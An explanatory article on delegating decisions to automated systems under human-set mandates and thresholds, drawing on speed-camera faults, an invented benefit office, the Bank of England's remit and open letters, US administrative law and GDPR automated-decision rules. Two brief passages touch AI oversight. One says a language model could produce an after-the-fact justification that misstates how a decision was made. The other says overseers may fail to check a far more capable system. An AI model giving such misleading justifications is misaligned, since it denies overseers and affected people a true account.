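# Delegating decisions to automated systems within human-set mandates and thresholds

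## What it means to delegate a decision within a mandate

When a principal delegates a decision, a delegate makes it on the principal's behalf. The delegate can be a person, body or system. The principal usually sets a mandate, which consists of the objective and the limits the delegate must respect. Many mandates also contain thresholds, which are stated values at which the delegate must act, stop or refer the case to a person. The delegate's discretion is any remaining freedom to choose among outcomes the rules permit.

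For most of history the delegates were people, such as officials, judges and committees. Governments now also delegate to software, and the practice has spread quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to the body that advises US federal agencies on procedure, cites a 2020 count of 157 uses of artificial intelligence across 64 agencies. A survey by Congress's audit office two years later found more than 1,200. That survey included planned uses as well as current ones, so the rise is smaller than it looks, though Karanicolas thinks both counts probably missed many uses.

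### Three jobs

Every delegation of a decision within a mandate involves three jobs: setting the objective and limits, computing the result in each case, and enforcing it. Enforcement means putting the result into effect, for example by stopping a payment, issuing a fine or halting trade.

A speed camera shows how work can be divided between people and an automated system. Legislators and road authorities set a speed limit to reduce crashes. The camera measures a car's speed, compares the reading with the limit and photographs the car if the reading is too high. The police then fine or prosecute the driver.

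Different bodies can hold these jobs, and each then depends on work done by others. In England, the state-owned company National Highways supplies the roadside technology, while the police decide on enforcement and rely on the data they receive, according to Tracy Westall, who led an independent review of a camera fault (Primary Ignition, *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas caused*, 2026). The fault affected variable limits, which appear on electronic signs and change during the day. Simon Lightwood, then a transport minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that there was sometimes a slight delay between sign and camera (*Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*). A driver might see a sign for 60 mph while the camera still applied the earlier limit of 40 (Highways News, *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for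 speeding*). About 2,650 of some 6 million activations on the affected cameras were wrong, and not all of those led to enforcement.

The cameras used a different limit from the one people had set, and the police then acted on a comparison with the wrong number. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the cameras misread anyone's speed.

Some authorities check a camera's result before enforcing it. In the Australian state of Victoria, a fixed camera records each speed twice, with two independent units, and the readings must match. Two qualified officers must then agree that the driver committed an offence, and the police review their assessment before a fine is sent, according to the Victorian Government's *Speed verification*. Staff at New Zealand's transport agency also review the camera's data, confirming that the vehicle is identifiable, the equipment is accurate and the camera had the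 correct speed limit, according to NZTA's *How we confirm a safety camera offence*. The check on the speed limit is the one relevant to the English fault, because two matching speed readings give no protection if the camera compares both with an out-of-date limit.

### An invented benefit office

The same three jobs appear in less visible settings. An invented benefit office, for example, handles 100,000 claims a year and overpays 2,000 of them, perhaps because a claimant's earnings rose or someone filled in a form wrongly. The base rate, the share of all cases that warrant action, is 2%. Nobody knows in advance which claims will be overpaid. A program scores each claim for how likely an overpayment is, and it can issue repayment demands.

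Here the legislature and the head of the office set the objective, to recover money paid in error, and the limits, such as how much the office may take from a household at once. The program computes the scores. Enforcement consists of a letter demanding the money and, if the claimant does not pay, a deduction from later benefits. The office and its figures are fictional, but governments have run similar schemes, including Australia's Robodebt, which claimed welfare debts based on averaged income figures.

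### Advice and automatic effect

The office could show the score to an official, who decides whether to write to the claimant, or it could let the program send the demand automatically once the score passes a threshold. The computation may be the same in both set-ups, but only in the first does an official have to act before the claimant is affected.

Many public systems in use are advisory. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model's risk scores to help screen child welfare cases. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model to predict which veterans are at higher risk of suicide and need care soonest. A system whose result takes effect by itself would look more like the one the legal scholar Cary Coglianese imagines for disability benefits in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021). It would import a claimant's medical records and determine whether the claimant meets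 a stated probability threshold to qualify.

In practice, it can be unclear whether the official or the program is deciding. Karanicolas warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful, and review could easily fail in this way in the benefit office. An official with a long queue of flagged claims and two minutes for each may approve them all, in which case the program is effectively making the decisions. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) makes a broader objection, that the human reviewer often arrives after others have already chosen the objective, the data and the trade-offs. The discretion then lies in the design, where the reviewer cannot see it. His main example is a hypothetical city, so it doesn't show how often reviewers fail. Even if he is right, reviewers can still be useful, because an official who cannot change the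 program's objective can notice that a payslip belongs to the wrong person.

### Rules, learned models and agents

The delegate can be a fixed rule in code, a model learned from data, or an AI agent that plans its own steps. An office can't tell which of these it has bought from the label "artificial intelligence" alone. The definition Karanicolas adopts, from the US standards institute NIST, covers any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, with more or less autonomy.

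With a fixed rule, people write down every step. The benefit office might compare the earnings on each claim with tax records and flag any claim where the gap exceeds a set sum. Anyone with the rule and the records can work out the result by hand. This makes mistakes easier to find, but someone still has to check for them. The English cameras used a very simple rule and still produced wrong activations from 2021 to 2025.

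With a learned model, people choose the objective and supply past cases, and a training procedure finds the pattern. The office would supply old claims that its staff had already checked, and the model would score new claims by how closely they resemble the overpaid ones. Coglianese contrasts this with traditional statistics, in which an analyst selects the variables and can point to a coefficient for each. Machine-learning algorithms do not usually tie a result to particular variables, so the office could know that a claim scored high, and that high scores are usually right, without being able to say why that claim scored high.

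An AI agent receives a task and works out how to do it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe such systems as combining the ability to generate text and other content with autonomous decision-making and action. They give the example of an assistant that helps a citizen apply for a housing subsidy by interpreting what the person writes, retrieving the relevant data, filling in the forms and submitting them. An agent in the benefit office might look up employment records, write to an employer for payslips, calculate the debt and send the demand, in an order nobody had specified. Its mandate would have to cover the steps as well as the result, including which files it may open and which letters it may send.

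### The principal-agent problem

Economists and political scientists call the standard difficulty with delegation the principal-agent problem. The delegate knows more about the work than the principal does and may pursue different goals. For example, a minister sees how many claims the benefit office closed but not which files the officials read carefully, and the officials may prefer the easy ones. Principals usually respond with inspection, pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal.

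Wuttke and colleagues took six assumptions from the standard model of this problem and asked whether each holds when a government delegates to an AI system.

- The delegate's actions affect the principal's results. This plainly holds for a system that processes tax returns or flags welfare fraud.
- The principal cannot observe the actions and has to judge by outcomes. The opacity of many models makes this worse.
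- The delegate is self-interested and may shirk. Software has no interests, but its outputs can still diverge from the principal's goals because of biased training data, errors in the model or a badly defined objective.
- A unified principal sets the terms. Policymakers and senior administrators fill this role.
- Both sides know the rules, and the delegate optimises rationally. The software does follow its objective, though its managers may not foresee what it will do in new situations.
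- The principal can dictate terms. Outside vendors and standardised tools weaken this power, and an office that has lost its human expertise cannot easily take the work back.

The paper concludes that all six apply, which seems generous. It treats a malfunction as if it were self-interest, and its assumption about bargaining power often fails. But the gap in knowledge and the divergence from the principal's aims remain, and those two are enough to produce the problem.

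When a decision is delegated to a program, the remedies change more than the problem does. A program has no career or reputation to lose, so rewards and threats can only work on the people who design, sell, buy and run it. After the English camera fault, the Home Office revoked the system's type approval, which makes a camera's data easier to admit as evidence, and National Highways moved to end its contract with the supplier, as Primary Ignition reported. The revocation effectively switched off 154 cameras, according to Auto Express's *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*.

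An automated system also has an advantage as a delegate because it has no interests of its own. Coglianese argues that algorithms pose no risk of corruption, or of capture by the industries an agency regulates, as long as their designers answer to the public and define the objective without self-interest. That condition matters because the risk moves from thousands of officials to a much smaller group of designers, who may be easier to watch but whose choices affect every case.

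Software also behaves identically in every copy, whereas officials differ. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one US disability benefits office, whose approval rates ranged from below 10% to above 90%. Differences between their cases are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. A single program replacing the fifteen judges would treat identical claims alike, but it would also repeat any mistake in every claim the mistake affected, while a careless judge's mistakes affect only that judge's cases. Lightwood told Parliament that when the camera fault emerged, police chiefs had forces cancel pending cases, including tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, whether or not the fault had affected them.

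Speed also matters, because a program could score all 100,000 claims overnight and send its letters the next morning, well before the first complaint reached anyone able to stop it.

### Reasons for delegating, and the main worries

Speed and volume are the most common reasons to automate. Wuttke and colleagues cite an estimate that the British government carries out roughly a billion small transactions a year, such as passport renewals and tax returns. Many of these follow standard rules. Consistency is another reason, as the variation in the disability judges' decisions suggests. Supporters also hope that automated decisions will be more accurate.

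A less obvious reason to delegate is commitment. When a principal fixes a rule in advance and delegates applying it, the rule is harder to bend later under pressure. Governments let independent central banks set interest rates partly for this reason. Delegating to software also requires the principal to be more exact about what it wants, because a machine-learning system's objective must be stated in mathematical terms. Coglianese expects this to push legislatures to write clearer statutes.

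Many of the worries are that automation can weaken three properties people expect of public decisions. One is accountability, which means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. If a program demands money from the wrong claimant, the office using it may blame the supplier, and the supplier may blame the office's data.

Verifiability means that someone other than the operator can check whether the system followed its mandate. This does not require a full account of how the system works. Coglianese compares an algorithm to a thermometer. An agency that penalises a food company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain exactly how it works. The comparison suits a single instrument, but in England the fault lay between two devices, and testing only the camera's speed readings would have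 missed it.

Contestability means that an affected person can challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Dashcam footage from a member of the public exposed the camera fault, which Westall wrote might otherwise have stayed undetected. A claimant who receives a repayment demand rarely has comparable evidence of how the office calculated the amount.

Other worries are that a model may pick up bias from past decisions, that the office may become unable to work without the system, and that people may lose human contact. Coglianese favours automation, but because of this last worry he proposes a right to human empathy, though he would not grant a right to a human decision.

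Wuttke and colleagues showed members of the British public short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services, some run by people and some with AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions emphasized that nobody could assess the system, reverse the delegation or contest its results, trust and perceived control both fell sharply. Respondents judged only a few lines of text, so people who have dealt with an automated office might answer differently.

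## What delegation to independent regulators shows

Legislatures delegated important decisions to unelected experts long before they could delegate them to software. Central banks set interest rates, for example, and agencies write safety rules for cars and medicines. Voters cannot dismiss these experts, so lawyers and economists have argued for decades about when this kind of delegation is acceptable and how to write the mandate. Much of their reasoning also applies to automated systems, although some of it depends on the delegate being a person.

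### When to insulate a decision-maker

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed principles in his book *Unelected Power* and summarised some of them in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. They mainly concern agencies whose leaders the executive cannot easily dismiss or direct, and whose budgets the legislature has little control over.

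Tucker argues for insulating an agency from politics when this makes a commitment to a policy credible. Politicians facing an election may abandon a long-term policy that most people support, whereas officials who do not compete for votes can stick to it, provided their reputations depend on achieving the goal. He thinks expertise, the usual defence of these agencies, is necessary but does not justify handing over the decision, because experts could publish advice and let politicians decide.

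By this reasoning, the legislature has to state an objective clear enough to monitor. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the officials have kept to it, and their reputations are not at stake. The objective also needs broad support, across parties and among the public. Tucker notes that nobody seriously campaigns for high and volatile inflation, while opinion on environmental policy is badly split. The case for an insulated agency is therefore much stronger in monetary policy.

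Commitment problems occur throughout government, however, so if they were reason enough to delegate, a legislature could hand almost everything to independent agencies. Tucker therefore adds that elected politicians should keep the big choices about distribution and basic values. He accepts that which choices those are is itself a political question. Many existing agencies fail his standards. He criticises the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, because its single head has too much power and its objectives are vague and conflicting. He puts much of the blame on legislators, who have an incentive to delegate without setting clear goals.

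In the invented benefit office, the goal of recovering overpayments is easy to monitor and probably has wide support. How much to take from a poor household each month is a distributional choice, so under Tucker's limit the legislature would make it. His argument about expertise is harder to apply. If the program's only advantage is spotting overpayments better than officials do, that is a reason to show officials its scores, but the office would need a further reason, such as volume or consistency, to let the program send demands by itself. Tucker's strictest tests, however, are for delegates insulated from politics, so they would not cover a program that a minister can change at any time.

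### The commitment problem

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account of the commitment problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government promises low inflation, and firms and unions trust the promise when they set prices and wages. The government can then briefly raise output and jobs by letting inflation run higher than they expected. Firms and unions foresee this, so they don't believe the promise and build higher inflation into prices and wages from the start. The country ends up with more inflation and no extra output, even though everyone made the best choice open to them at each step.

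Robert Barro and David Gordon later put the argument into a simple model, and a version with invented numbers shows how it works. Output rises above its normal level by 1% for each point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. The government would like output 2% above normal, and it wants to minimise this loss:

(inflation − target)² + 0.5 × (output gap − 2)²

If the government could bind itself to the target, inflation would be on target, output would be normal and the loss would be 2. If people believed the promise and the government broke it, its best choice would be inflation two-thirds of a point above target, for a loss of about 1.3. Because people expect the government to break its promise, inflation settles a full point above target, where a further surprise would increase the loss. Output is back to normal and the loss is 3, so the government is worse off than if it could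 bind itself.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed to remedy this by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who gave output a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5 would leave inflation only 0.2 of a point above target. But the same banker would do less to protect output when costs rose suddenly. Rogoff therefore concluded that the best appointee cares more about inflation than the public does, but still cares about output.

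Some central bankers doubt that the temptation is as strong as the model assumes. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued that central bankers can avoid the problem by not trying to push output above its sustainable level. The temptation probably matters more for a minister before an election than for a career official, which is why Tucker argues for keeping the two separate.

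### The Bank of England's mandate

The Bank of England works under a mandate of this kind. A 1998 Act gives it the objective of price stability and, subject to that, of supporting the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. The Treasury defines price stability and must restate the definition at least once a year. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, kept it at a 2% annual rise in consumer prices, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026). The target is symmetric, so inflation that is too low also counts as a miss. The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) then sets its interest rate, Bank Rate.

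The committee does not have to hit 2% every month regardless of the cost. The Treasury's instructions, known as the remit, say that trying to do so after a shock may cause "undesirable volatility in output". Harrison and Waldron (2026), in *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, express this balance as a loss function, a formula for how bad an outcome is:

L = E Σ βˢ [(π − π*)² + λ(y − y*)²]

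π is inflation and π* is the 2% target. Output is y, and y* is potential output, roughly what the economy can produce without adding to inflation. The formula squares both gaps, so a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one. Σ adds up the losses over all future periods, β makes distant periods count for less, and E means the committee has to work with expected values. The weight λ sets how much a gap in output matters compared with a gap in inflation.

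The remit implies that λ is above zero but doesn't give its value. Harrison and Waldron say the remit can be seen as an incomplete contract, in which the government sets the broad terms and leaves the committee to decide exactly what it is trying to achieve. Mark Carney, then the Governor, suggested in 2017 that a λ of 0.25 was broadly consistent with the committee's past behaviour.

The choice of λ can make a large difference. Suppose a rise in import costs pushes inflation 2 points above target, and inflation falls by half a point for every 1% that output drops below potential. These numbers are invented, and the calculation uses the one-period version of the formula.

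| Weight on output (λ) | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 4% below potential |
| 0.25 | 3.0% | 2% below potential |
| 0.75 | 3.5% | 1% below potential |

The remit effectively rules out the first row, but committees using either of the other weights could say they were following it. One would accept a fall in output twice as large as the other would, along with the job losses that come with it.

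No single λ is right in every situation, either. When energy prices jump, petrol and heating bills rise quickly, and much of that effect may have passed before a change in interest rates can influence it. Harrison and Waldron say this may justify a higher λ. If wages and other prices then start rising in response, a lower λ may be appropriate to keep higher inflation from becoming normal. The committee must judge which of these is happening without being able to measure potential output directly, and estimates of the output gap can change a lot years later. Outsiders cannot check whether the committee struck the right balance as easily as they can check whether inflation was 2%.

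### A threshold that triggers an explanation

The remit also contains a threshold. If inflation is more than 1 percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England* lists what the letter should cover: why inflation has moved, what the committee is doing, how long inflation should take to return to target, what trade-off the committee has made with output, and how this meets the government's objectives. The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the next MPC meeting, which gives the committee time to settle its strategy. If inflation is still outside the range three months later, the Governor must write again.

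Inflation was 3.0% in February 2026, just within the range, and 3.3% in March. In his letter of 30 April, the Governor attributed most of the unexpected rise to motor fuel, after conflict in the Middle East restricted shipping and raised oil prices (Bailey, 2026). He expected inflation to be 3.3% again in the third quarter, 1.4 percentage points higher than the Bank had forecast in February. The committee left Bank Rate at 3.75%.

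Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, replied the same day. Her letter (HM Treasury, 2026) supported the committee's independence and listed the government's own measures against rising prices, such as freezing rail fares and taking £150 off energy bills.

Breaches of the same threshold have accompanied different interest rate decisions. *Governor Open Letter December 2025* (Bailey, 2025) reported inflation of 3.2%, down from 3.6% a month earlier. The committee had just voted 5–4 to cut Bank Rate from 4% to 3.75% (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025*, 2025). In August 2026 inflation rose from 2.9% to 3.1% (The Business Times, *UK inflation rises to five-month high before BOE decision*), and the committee voted 6–3 to hold the rate (Bank of England statement in Dow Jones Newswires, *DOKUMENTATION/Erklärung der Bank of England zur Ratssitzung*, 2026). Another round of letters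 followed (Bank of England, *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation*, 2026).

The committee eventually raised the rate to 4% on 5 November, by 8 votes to 1. Inflation had reached 3.5% in September, and the Bank expected it to peak at an average of 4.8% in the second quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023*. The forecast contributed more to the rate increase than the threshold did, as inflation had already crossed the threshold several times.

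The open-letter requirement therefore leaves the committee's discretion intact but obliges the committee to explain how it has used that discretion. Harrison and Waldron argue that the exchange can expose the committee's implied choice of λ to public scrutiny, because the Chancellor responds with a view on whether the balance is right. The April letters did not do this very well. Bailey said that inflation would return to target "in the medium term", but gave no date and no estimate of the lost output. Reeves gave no opinion on whether the committee had struck the right balance.

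It is also hard to predict how often a threshold will be crossed. Charlie Bean, an economist and later a deputy governor, estimated in 1998 that inflation would be more than a point off target perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. But the Bank had been independent for ten years before its Governor had to write the first letter, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026).

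Critics also want to know what happens after the explanation. Castañeda and Romero, in *A plea to enhance the Bank of England's accountability*, point out that inflation peaked at 11.1% in 2022, a year after the Bank's central forecast had it reaching 4–5%. They ask who is responsible, and whether the public could name any member of the committee besides the Governor. The government can change the remit and has a large say in appointments, and the 1998 Act lets the Treasury give the Bank directions in extreme economic circumstances. But these powers are too broad to be a good response to one bad forecast.

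The overall record is better than that episode suggests. Inflation has averaged 2.5% since the Bank became independent in 1997, compared with 7.3% in the thirty years before, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). Independence does not explain all of the improvement. Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992, when ministers still set interest rates, and the Bank's first decade of independence had few of the shocks that force a choice between controlling inflation and supporting output.

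### Fixed rules and the value choices they leave

Milton Friedman wanted to remove most of this discretion. He distrusted independent central banks because they gave a few people great power without effective political control, and made policy depend on who those people were. He proposed that the legislature set a steady growth rate for the money supply, of a few percent a year, and have the central bank carry it out. The bank would then exercise hardly any judgement, and a computer could do most of the work.

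The rule works only if the link between money and spending stays fairly stable. In the 1980s it did not, and governments that had adopted money targets, including Britain's, gave them up. Friedman said in 2003 that targeting the quantity of money had not been a success. Events since then give his supporters some encouragement. Castañeda and Romero note that broad money in Britain grew at an annualised rate of more than 19% in the three months to June 2020, well before inflation rose sharply. This is a reason to watch the money supply, but a fixed rule has to work well in all years, and one successful warning doesn't show that it would.

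John Taylor published a more flexible rule in 1993. It calculates the interest rate as 2 plus inflation, plus half the gap between inflation and a 2% target, plus half the output gap. With inflation of 3.3% and no output gap, it gives 5.95%, far above the 3.75% that the MPC chose in April 2026. The rule might have been right, but its result depends heavily on the first number in the formula, Taylor's assumption about the normal interest rate after inflation. If that rate is now 1% instead of 2%, the rule gives 4.95%. A machine could apply either version perfectly, but somebody would still have to decide which to use.

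In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), the political philosopher Jens van 't Klooster argues that a government cannot delegate monetary policy, even under a narrow mandate, without also delegating value judgements. Choosing the unspecified λ requires such a judgement, because higher prices and fewer jobs affect different people. Buying and selling government bonds raises similar issues, because it affects borrowing costs and the public finances. The 2% target does not specify how fast the Bank should sell bonds, and in September 2026 the MPC set the pace at £20 billion a year.

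This is a serious problem for Tucker's limit on distributional choices, at least on a strict reading. Tucker can reply that he only wants politicians to keep the *big* choices, and that the annual remit and the open letters let them step in. The reply is stronger when politicians use those opportunities. Choosing a threshold for sending demands in the benefit office would raise the same question, because the threshold determines how many people receive a wrong demand so that the office can recover a given sum.

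### Tools from US administrative law

The United States delegates to many agencies whose objectives are much vaguer than a 2% inflation target, so it relies more on controlling how they decide. Courts and Congress have developed four main tools for this.

- **Intelligible principle.** Congress must give an agency a principle to follow when it delegates the power to make rules. The Supreme Court set out this test in 1928, but has struck down statutes under it only in 1935, and has accepted standards as loose as "the public interest". Tucker complains that judges have turned the phrase into a term of art that means little to citizens.
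- **Reasons on the record.** A court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Under the *Chenery* decision of 1943, government lawyers cannot rescue a decision by thinking of a better reason later.
- **Hard-look review.** A court checks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and the obvious alternatives. In *State Farm* (1983), regulators had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, because they thought manufacturers would fit belts that people could simply detach. The Supreme Court sent the decision back, since the regulators had not explained why they did not just require airbags.
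- **Public comment.** Under an Act of 1946, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. This can bring in facts the agency did not have, but it is slow, and well-funded groups tend to submit more.

Caputo applied these tools to AI in 2025. In the benefit office example, a court would probably accept an instruction to "reduce overpayments" as an intelligible principle, but a programmer could learn almost nothing from it about how many wrong demands are acceptable. Public comment could help if the office published its proposed rule and threshold before using them. Employers might point out that seasonal workers' monthly pay varies so much that an annual average is misleading.

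A court applying hard-look review would then ask whether the office had dealt with that objection and had considered asking for payslips before demanding money. The court would not need to understand every part of the model, since it would be reviewing a decision people had made about the model.

The rule about reasons on the record is the hardest to carry over. The office can save the data, the program version and the score behind each demand, but if the program is a learned model, these may not amount to a reason that a claimant or judge could assess. A language model could write a fluent justification afterwards, but like the lawyers' after-the-fact arguments in *Chenery*, it might not describe how the decision was actually made.

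### Who can dismiss an independent official

These tools control how an agency decides, but they do not determine who can dismiss its leaders. The US Supreme Court took up that question in *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*.

Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed her in March 2025 without claiming any of these. Slaughter challenged her dismissal, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same restriction. The government argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it.

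Lisa Cook's case concerned the Federal Reserve, whose governors the president can remove only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump said he was removing her over allegations that she had made false statements in mortgage applications before joining the Fed. Cook denied wrongdoing. She argued that conduct before she took office was not a valid cause, and that she had received no proper notice or hearing. The government argued that courts should not second-guess the president's judgement of what counts as cause.

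The two sides disagree about what makes an agency accountable. The government argues that voters can hold someone responsible for an agency only if the president they elect controls it. Defenders of independence answer that agencies are accountable through the statutes Congress writes, the reasons they must give and the courts that review their decisions. They also worry that an official whom the president can fire at any time cannot credibly commit to anything the president dislikes.

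The Fed complicates this disagreement because many people who want presidential control of other agencies still want an independent central bank. In a preliminary order about two officials at other agencies in May 2025, the Court's majority called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with its own historical tradition. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that the Fed's independence rests on the same constitutional foundation as that of other agencies. Tucker's principles would offer a different reason to treat the Fed separately: monetary policy has a serious commitment problem and an objective that most people share, whereas many regulators must weigh competing values.

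Cook's case also raises the point that a rule allowing the president to remove officials only for cause gives them little protection unless somebody else can check whether the cause is genuine.

### How far the comparison carries

An automated delegate has no career to protect, so Tucker's mechanism for keeping officials to their mandate does not work on it directly. The program does not need that mechanism to keep applying a fixed rule the day before an election, but the people who can edit it face the temptation to change the rule. If a minister can quietly raise the benefit office's threshold in an election year so that fewer voters receive demands, automation has not produced any commitment. The equivalent of job security would be a legal restriction on who can change the settings and a public record of each change.

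Software looks easier to remove than an official, since an office can switch off or replace a program without showing cause. This gives elected politicians the kind of control that the government wanted in *Slaughter*. It also means that the program, unlike an official who can refuse an unlawful order or resign in public, cannot protect people from a minister who wants it to do something improper.

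MPC members also vote individually and explain their votes, which is more informative than a single result would be. In November 2026, for example, Catherine Mann wanted a larger rise than the rest of the committee, while Swati Dhingra and Alan Taylor said they would want stronger evidence before supporting more, Reuters reported. The public can tell from a 5–4 vote that a decision was close. A program can report a probability, and an office can compare the results of several models, but models trained on the same data may agree for the wrong reason.

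The difference in speed affects what thresholds should do. The MPC normally meets eight times a year, and its decisions take months to work through the economy. An explanation published several weeks after inflation crosses 3% can still influence what happens next. The benefit office's program could send thousands of wrong demands before anyone finished writing an explanation. A fast system therefore needs thresholds that stop it or refer cases to a person, and the explanation can come later.

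Software seems to differ from most officials in that copying spreads its mistakes, but the difference is less clear for central banks. Bank Rate is a single decision that affects everyone in the country, so a mistake by the Monetary Policy Committee spreads as widely as a mistake in a national computer system. The forecast before inflation peaked in 2022 is an example. The committee does have nine members who can disagree before a decision takes effect. A program has an equivalent, such as a separate check by people with different data, only if its operator adds one.

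Rost made a more basic objection in 2026, that oversight assumes the overseer and the overseen have roughly comparable minds. Judges, MPs and central bankers have different training, but they can follow each other's arguments and recognise common excuses. On this view, overseers' approval would not mean much if a system were far more capable than they were, or reached its results in ways they could not follow. The comparison with regulators would then fail however well the mandate was written, because regulators and their overseers are all human.

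The objection is weaker where overseers can check the outcome without following the reasoning. All MPs can see that inflation is 3.3%, even though few could reproduce the Bank's forecasts. This is largely why Tucker insists on a monitorable objective. In the benefit office, a payslip can show that a claimant owed nothing, however sophisticated the program that calculated a debt.

Rost's point has more force where there is no such outcome to check, and it applies to some extent even when people oversee other people. MPs judging whether the MPC chose the right balance between inflation and output must rely on estimates of potential output, many of which come from the Bank itself. If a program also supplied the evidence for judging it, its overseers would be worse off than MPs, because they could not question it as MPs can question a governor. The office would therefore need to get its payslips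 from a source other than the program.

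## Deciding which decisions to delegate

A payslip can settle whether a claimant was overpaid, which makes that decision easier to hand to a machine than most. Before delegating any decision, a principal can ask five questions, in this order:

1. Does the decision turn on facts or on judgement?
2. Are the facts reliably recorded?
3. Can the office undo a wrong result?
4. Can someone check afterwards whether the result was correct?
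5. How many people does the decision affect?

The first two questions show whether a program could get the answer right. The others concern how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether anyone would notice it.

### The five questions in the benefit office

The benefit office's decision to recover money involves several decisions. One is whether the office paid someone 300 too much in March, which is a question of fact once the law has fixed how earnings reduce a benefit. Another is whether repayment would cause hardship, which is a question of judgement. A legislature can make this a question of fact too, for instance by defining hardship as having less than 800 a month after rent. A program could apply that definition, but a household with 820 and a broken boiler would get no help. A learned model could instead predict from old files whether an official would have found hardship, though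 it would miss anything the files don't record.

The records also have to cover the right period. Suppose a fruit picker earns 12,000 between May and October, then has no work for six months and claims a benefit open only to people who earn 500 a month or less. If the program spreads his annual earnings evenly, he appears to earn 1,000 every month, so it wrongly finds an overpayment in all six months of his claim. Australia's Robodebt relied on this kind of averaging. Monthly payroll records would give the right answer. The program's risk score isn't a recorded fact, so a high score is a good reason to review the claim but not to demand repayment.

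The office can withdraw a letter or refund a deduction, but a refund six months later does not reverse an eviction. Waiting two months between the demand and the first deduction would make more mistakes reversible. Who bears the mistake also matters. Wrongly approving a claim costs the office some money, but wrongly refusing one can leave a household with nothing, so an office might automate approvals and send possible refusals to officials.

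Payslips make it possible to check a demand afterwards. Bail decisions are harder to check, because a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court. The benefit office has a milder version of this problem. If it investigates only the claims its program flags, it will not find out about the overpayments the program missed.

When a decision affects many people, automating it is easier to justify, but a mistake can do more harm. Building and testing a program would not be worthwhile for a dozen cases a year, whereas 100,000 claims could justify the cost. At that volume, though, a single fault could affect thousands of households. High volume is therefore a reason to test more and start small, but it is seldom enough by itself to settle whether to delegate.

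These answers suggest splitting the work as follows.

| Part of the decision | Who makes it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which claims to check | Program | A poor choice mostly wastes an official's time |
| Calculating the overpayment | Program, if it has monthly payroll records | This is arithmetic, and a payslip can confirm it |
| Sending the demand | Program if the payroll records show a debt, otherwise an official | The office can withdraw a letter, although some people will pay money they don't owe |
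| Deducting money from a disputed debt | Official | A household may not recover from the loss |
| Waiving a debt because of hardship | Official | This requires judgement |

Most questions about whether to delegate a decision are matters of degree, and the office answering them is often the one that wants to automate. Legislatures therefore settle some of these questions in advance.

### Article 22 and the Uber fine

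The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions mainly according to their effect on the person. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A benefit office would normally need the third, so its legislature would have to authorise automatic demands.

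In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, the benefit office could not avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every score without reviewing it.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and the authority found that the software permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low.

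The Dutch data protection authority held that Uber's decisions to block drivers' accounts were automated because no person took part in them, and that they significantly affected drivers, who could not earn through Uber while blocked. This account comes from *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that first received the drivers' complaint. Uber also failed to tell drivers enough about the process, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, which coordinates Europe's data protection regulators.

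Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that its policies included human reviews and a way to dispute suspensions. It also called the fine disproportionate because low ratings had led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and deactivations in other years. A later review can put a driver back to work, but it doesn't refute the finding that nobody was involved when the driver's income stopped.

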